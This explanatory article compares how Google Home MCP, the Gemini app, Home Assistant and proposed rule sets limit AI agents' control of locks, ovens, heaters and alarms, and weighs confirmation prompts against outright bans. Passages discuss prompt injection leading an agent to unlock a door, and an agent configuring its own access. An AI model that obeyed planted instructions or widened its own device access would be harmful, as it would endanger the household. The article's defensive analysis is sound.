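Home MCP is the server that connects outside agents to a Google Home. According to Constantin, Google opened it to early access on 16 September 2026, in English and only for US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan. Any agent that supports MCP can connect, control the home's devices and read their event history.

It is unclear whether Google blocks all lock commands or only unlocking. Constantin writes in the article's introduction that Google still blocks unlocking, but in the summary describes door locks as off limits altogether. An agent could lock the front door at bedtime only if the limit applies just to unlocking.

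Blocking an agent from unlocking the door does not limit what it can find out. Early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras, and a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. Somebody who took control of such an agent could learn when the house is usually empty or when the children are alone.

Google's documentation, which Constantin quotes, warns that connecting an agent can cause "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". To connect one, the owner has to create a project on Google's cloud service, turn on access to the home and configure a sign-in screen. Google suggests asking the agent to do this. That saves the owner tedious work, but the agent then helps to set up its own access, which the owner should control.

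Google wrote its developer policies for companies that build apps and devices, and it is unclear whether they also bind a household that connects an agent. If they do, three of them would restrict the agent well beyond the front door:

- Changes to a device's settings need the user's knowledge and consent, and the user must be able to reverse them easily. Preheating the oven at night on the agent's own initiative would break this rule.
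- An app may not run a programme that changes settings mainly to save energy, unless Google approves it in writing. This could stop an agent from turning down the heating to cut the bill, although most schemes treat less heat as the safe direction.
- An app may not bypass the platform's safety protections, even by accident. An agent that answered a PIN challenge with a stored number would probably be doing that.

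### The Gemini app since 2024

Google has restricted its Gemini chatbot in a similar way since it first gave the app control of home devices. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quoted the original help page, which ruled out "some actions" on security devices such as gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Gemini could control lights and power, heating and cooling, curtains, televisions, and appliances such as washers and coffee makers. Google's list of supported devices also included heaters, according to T3's *Google upgrades Gemini app with more natural smart home controls*.

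The help page later became less specific. The version quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta* gives only one example, unlocking a door, which Google still used in 2026. Both versions give examples rather than a full list, so the change doesn't necessarily mean Google has relaxed the rule for cameras and garage doors. Tom's Guide adds that Gemini cannot complete any action that needs a PIN. Google requires device makers to ask for a PIN before opening a garage door, switching off a camera or disarming an alarm, so Gemini probably still can't do any of these.

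Nuki says the PIN limitation blocks both locking and unlocking by voice, but Google does not require a PIN for locking. Google may be blocking all voice commands to the lock instead of only the unlock command. Or Nuki's notice may be too broad, because Nuki tells customers on the same help page to test their connection by asking Google to lock the door.

When Gemini can't carry out a request, it opens the Google Home app or links to it, and the user can unlock the door there. This protects against misunderstandings because a person has to carry out the command. It is also much less annoying than a plain refusal, at least for someone who is holding a phone and can use it.

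Gemini cannot start routines either, which closes the gap that exposed scripts leave open in Home Assistant.

Google is less cautious about new devices. Once a user connects Google Home, Gemini can help control the same homes and devices as the user's account, including any added later. If the user adds a connected oven, for example, Gemini gets access to it without anyone approving that separately.

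Google also tells users on its help page that home controls are for convenience only, and that they should not rely on Gemini for a request that could injure someone if it fails to start or stop. A heater that fails to stop is one example, yet heaters were on the list of supported devices. Google thus bars the agent from unlocking the door but leaves users to judge the danger from the heater.

### Home Assistant's settings

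Home Assistant does not sort commands by risk. The owner can limit an agent through exposure, described earlier, and through three settings in Home Assistant's documentation for MCP:

| Setting | Default for a new connection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offer all tools | On | Also includes tools that later additions to the system bring with them |
| Require an administrator account | On | Limits who can connect an agent |
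| Read-only | Off | If on, leaves only tools marked as changing nothing |

The administrator requirement can give a false sense of safety. It prevents a teenager with an ordinary account from connecting an agent, but an agent a parent connects can still reach devices the parent never exposed.

The read-only setting is too strict for most households, because the agent can't even switch on a lamp. It is useful for an agent that only answers questions, such as whether the oven is on. But it applies only to the main connection address. Each set of tools also has its own address, which these settings don't affect. A second agent connected through one of those addresses can still change things, even if the owner has made the main address read-only.

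A household that wants the agent to control a few devices can use the separate address for device control, which works with an ordinary account. The agent then has access only to devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The owner should check this list first, because it may include a front door lock that was exposed years ago for a voice assistant that recognised only a few phrases.

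Under this arrangement, the household can allow or bar commands but can't designate a class that requires confirmation, because Home Assistant leaves confirmation to the AI app. Claude does ask for confirmation, but choosing "always allow" for a lamp can also remove the prompt for the lock.

Apps may differ in how they ask for permission. The documentation describes a permission prompt for Claude, but for ChatGPT it mentions only a general warning that the user accepts while adding the connection. Accepting that warning gives blanket permission. Before giving an app access to a dangerous device, the owner should test it with a lamp to see whether it asks permission each time.

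### When the agent asks only for a missing detail

Benchmarks also contain assumptions about what an agent may do. *SMH-Bench*, developed by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The simulator accepts a command if the device supports the operation and the settings are within range. It has no step for a person to approve a dangerous command.

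One group of tasks contains ambiguous requests, including some that lack a necessary detail, and the agent is supposed to clarify them by asking a question. By this standard, if a user asked for the oven at 200 °C without giving a duration, the agent should ask how long, and could start the oven once the user answered "30 minutes".

Asking how long the oven should run keeps the agent from inventing a duration or leaving the oven on indefinitely. A person who has just specified both the temperature and the time has also come close to approving the command. But there may still be a plastic tray inside. And if the first request already includes a duration, the agent can start the oven without asking anything, even when the user is at the office.

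The researchers tested 13 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 85.2% of tasks overall in the better of two set-ups. It succeeded in 92% of the ambiguous tasks but only 64% of those involving schedules and automations. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are probably out of date. The gap still matters because a mistake in a schedule can repeat every day, while a wrong answer to an ambiguous request usually causes one wrong command.

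The scoring may also discourage caution. An agent succeeds at a control task if the home ends up in the requested state and unrelated devices stay as they were. An agent that asked whether the oven was empty before turning it on would probably fail if nobody in the simulation answered, because the oven would stay off. A developer who trained an agent to do well on such tasks would be training it not to ask for confirmation, so the platform would have to require it.

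### The same commands side by side

The next table compares platforms with two proposals described earlier, Windley's rules and the default settings of *Mesa-core*. A dash means the rules described here set no specific limit on that command. "Confirm-first" under Home Assistant assumes that the agent can reach the device and that nobody has chosen "always allow".

| Command | Google's PIN rules | Home MCP | Gemini app | Home Assistant with Claude | *Mesa-core* defaults | Windley's rules |
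|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | Confirm-first, with a PIN | Barred | Barred | Confirm-first | Barred | Barred |
| Lock the front door | Allowed | Unclear | Barred, according to Nuki | Confirm-first | Barred | Barred |
| Start the oven | – | – | – | Confirm-first | Confirm-first | Barred |
| Switch on the heater | – | – | Allowed | Confirm-first | Confirm-first | Barred |
| Open the main water valve | – | – | – | Confirm-first | Confirm-first | Barred |
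| Close the main water valve | – | – | – | Confirm-first | Confirm-first | Barred |
| Disarm the burglar alarm | Confirm-first, with a PIN | – | Barred | Confirm-first | Barred | Barred |
| Silence the smoke alarm | – | – | – | Confirm-first | Confirm-first | Barred |

No scheme in the table allows unlocking without conditions. The schemes disagree much more about switching on the heater. The Gemini app allows it, two schemes require confirmation first, and Windley's rules prohibit it. The Gemini entry is for heaters that the app recognises. The household's heater is on a smart plug, so Gemini may treat the command as switching on an ordinary power outlet, which the app also supports.

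A command marked with a dash may run or be denied, depending on the system. Google's PIN rules don't mention ovens, so an oven command runs without a challenge unless the maker adds one. Windley's rules don't mention ovens either, but they are written in Cedar, which denies anything no rule permits. This default is why the last column is so strict. It even bars the agent from closing the main valve when a pipe bursts, though closing it is usually the right thing to do.

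Another problem in the Home Assistant and *Mesa-core* columns is that a person can approve silencing the smoke alarm from anywhere. A general confirm-first default is too lenient for this command, so the owner needs to bar it separately.

### Why burglary often outranks fire

Google's rules are strictest about doors, cameras and alarms, and contain little about heat. METI is stricter about cooking appliances, most of which it considers unsuitable for remote operation. Google is also inconsistent, because its rules for automations forbid switching on a heater but the Gemini app can control one. Google may have reasoned that an automation can start a heater when nobody is near it, while a person who asks for heat is often in the room. This is plausible, although a person can also ask Gemini for heat while away from home.

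Some of the difference may come from how easily a platform can write a general rule. Unlocking a front door means much the same thing in every home, but the danger of a heater depends on what is next to it, and Google has no information about that. Google instead asks makers of hot appliances for a safety certificate, which leaves much of the judgement to the makers.

However, Google limits manufacturers' choices by expecting a certified device to offer on Google Home the functions it offers on other platforms. A heater maker that considers remote "on" too dangerous for Google Home, but offers it elsewhere, may therefore be refused certification. It may have to withdraw the command from every platform to keep it from Google's agents. Wi's proposal would give the manufacturer more influence, because the platform would have to respect the limits the manufacturer publishes.

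The ranking also depends on whether the designer is thinking of a mistake or an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a burglar tries the front door on one night in 5,000 and that something flammable is touching the heater on one night in 200. Mistakenly leaving the heater on overnight is then 25 times as likely to end badly as mistakenly leaving the door unlocked, and a fire can kill a sleeping family.

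If an attacker triggers the unlock command, they will choose a night when an accomplice is outside, so the chance that someone enters is close to 1 instead of 1 in 5,000. Few attackers would gain anything by turning on the heater. Unlocking therefore needs the stricter rule if the main danger is an attacker, but heating needs it if the main danger is a mistake by the agent. A household with an AI agent faces both dangers, so a strict rule for the door doesn't justify a lax one for the heater.

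### Checks designed for strangers

Many of the older checks assume an intruder. Tedee's *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?* justifies the PIN with the example of a stranger's voice on an answering machine. Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* describes a rule that seems to address the same concern. Anyone holding a locked phone can control "non-sensitive" devices, such as lights, but sensitive devices require more than possession of the phone.

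These checks establish whether a person is entitled to give a command, but not whether the agent has chosen the command the person wanted. A parent who says "secure the front door" is entitled to control the lock, but the agent can still choose "unlock".

Willison warned of prompt injection (the planted instructions described earlier), which combines the two. The outsider who plants the instructions does not need to unlock the phone or imitate anyone's voice, because the agent is already signed in. Willison took Google's limits on security devices as a sign that the company had considered this risk "at least a bit".

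A PIN and a prompt each leave some of these dangers open:

| Danger | PIN supplied by a person | Prompt that names the command | Barred command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger speaks to the agent | Stops it | Stops it if only residents can answer | Stops it |
| The agent chooses the opposite command | Stops it only if the person notices | Usually stops it | Stops it |
| Planted text makes the agent issue the command | Stops it if the agent cannot obtain the PIN | Stops it if the agent cannot answer | Stops it |
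| The person asks for something unsafe, such as heating an oven with a tray inside | Does nothing | Helps if the prompt asks about the tray | Stops it |

Barring the command works in every row, but the household also loses the command's legitimate uses. That loss is small for silencing a smoke alarm but much larger for operating an oven.

### One rule for a whole device

Raters in the Tyche study gave locking and unlocking different levels of risk, but several current products still make the owner choose what to protect by device rather than by command. *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, a guide from the smart-home platform Homey, tells owners to turn on PIN protection and select the locks, alarms and garage doors they want to protect. Zhou's proposal also keeps all lock operations together.

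PolicyLayer's catalogue goes further, rating as high-risk not only the tools for locks and burglar alarms but also those for thermostats, fans, robot vacuums and media players. A single tool controls blinds, curtains and garage doors. PolicyLayer sells controls for agents, so it has a reason to rate risks high. An owner who followed the catalogue would apply the same caution to changing a fan's speed as to unlocking the front door, and would soon want to turn the checks off.

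Rating by device has one advantage, which is that people can manage it. The owner of the invented household makes six decisions, one for each device. If each device had four commands, rating by command would take 24 decisions. In the largest home in *SMH-Bench*, which has 135 devices, it would take 540, and few people would make that many carefully.

The platform can supply a risk rating for each command and let the owner change the few that matter, but it has to do so before the owner connects an agent. Otherwise, owners will either expose all of a lock's commands or hide the lock, and a family that hides it loses the agent's help with locking up at night.

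### Who may confirm

Suppose a parent is at the office, a babysitter is at home, and the agent proposes to cook the lasagne in the oven. If Claude is connected to Home Assistant through the parent's account, the parent gets the confirmation prompt. Under Google's PIN rules, nobody has to confirm unless the oven's maker has added a check. METI would want someone who can see the oven to confirm, which here means the babysitter.

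These answers differ because approval can serve two purposes. It can show that someone with authority wants the command, or that someone who can see the situation considers it safe. The parent has the authority but can't see the oven, and the babysitter who can see it may not have permission to use it.

Authority matters most for unlocking a door. A visiting child can see who is outside but should not decide whether to let them in, so a PIN is a suitable check. For the oven, being able to see it matters most. Even the homeowner cannot tell from the office whether it is empty, so a button on the appliance is more suitable. Opening the main water valve requires both authority and a look at the pipes.

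The two approvals can come from different people. The babysitter could check the oven and press its remote-start button, and the parent could then approve 200 °C for 30 minutes. This is too much trouble for a lamp but reasonable for an oven in a house with small children.

### Should an agent ever unlock the door?

A flat ban on unlocking has two strong advantages. It holds whether the agent misunderstood the request, followed planted instructions or kept an old PIN in its memory, and it does not depend on a tired person reading a confirmation prompt properly.

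An example with invented numbers shows the difference between requiring confirmation and banning unlock commands. Suppose an agent handles 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, and turns one in 2,000 into an unlock command that nobody wanted. It would issue between three and four such commands a year. If people refuse nine out of ten of them when asked, the door still opens by mistake about once every three years, while a ban would prevent all of these mistakes.

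Banning agents from unlocking doors would inconvenience most families little, since they can still use a key, a keypad or the lock's own app. In the Gemini app, the fallback is already open on the screen. The case for a ban is especially strong with Home MCP because it accepts any agent that supports the protocol, and Google cannot know how each one stores a PIN or how well it resists instructions planted in text it reads.

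But some people would lose a great deal if an agent could not open doors for them. For example, a resident who cannot use a touch screen and needs help to get out of bed could ask an agent to open the door when a carer arrives each morning, and so decide for themselves whom to let in. If the agent can only open an app on a phone across the room, the resident still needs someone else's help.

A carer who comes at fixed hours can use a guest code, so the agent does not need to unlock the door. The code works less well when the agency sends a replacement, when a friend visits unexpectedly, or when the resident has fallen and paramedics are outside. Giving more people permanent codes would solve some of these problems, but they could then enter without the resident's agreement. Banning the agent from unlocking the door might therefore make this household less secure.

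People may also look for ways around a ban. When Gemini would not open ElPell's garage, a Google community specialist suggested switching back to the older assistant. A resident who depends on opening the door by voice has a strong reason to look for another workaround, and might connect an agent with full access to Home Assistant. That agent could unlock the door, but it could also switch on the heater and silence the smoke alarm.

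A platform could instead bar unlocking by default and let owners who need it change the setting to confirm-first. The approval method would have to suit the resident. A spoken PIN is a poor choice if the person outside can hear it or if the resident's speech is hard to recognise. A large button beside the bed might work better. The platform would announce "Unlock the front door?", show or describe the person outside, and unlock the door only if the resident pressed the button within a minute. The agent must not be able to press the button.

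This would still be unsafe for some residents, such as a person with dementia who might press the button for anyone who sounded friendly. In that home, the prompt could go to a relative or care service that can see the doorbell camera, and the resident could still refuse. This gives someone else a say in who enters the home, so the resident should agree to the arrangement while they are able to, and should be able to have it changed.

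Google could offer something similar to outside agents, because an MCP server can respond to a call by requesting a person's input. Until Google has a prompt that the agent cannot answer, blocking unlock commands through Home MCP is the better choice. There is much less reason to block lock commands.
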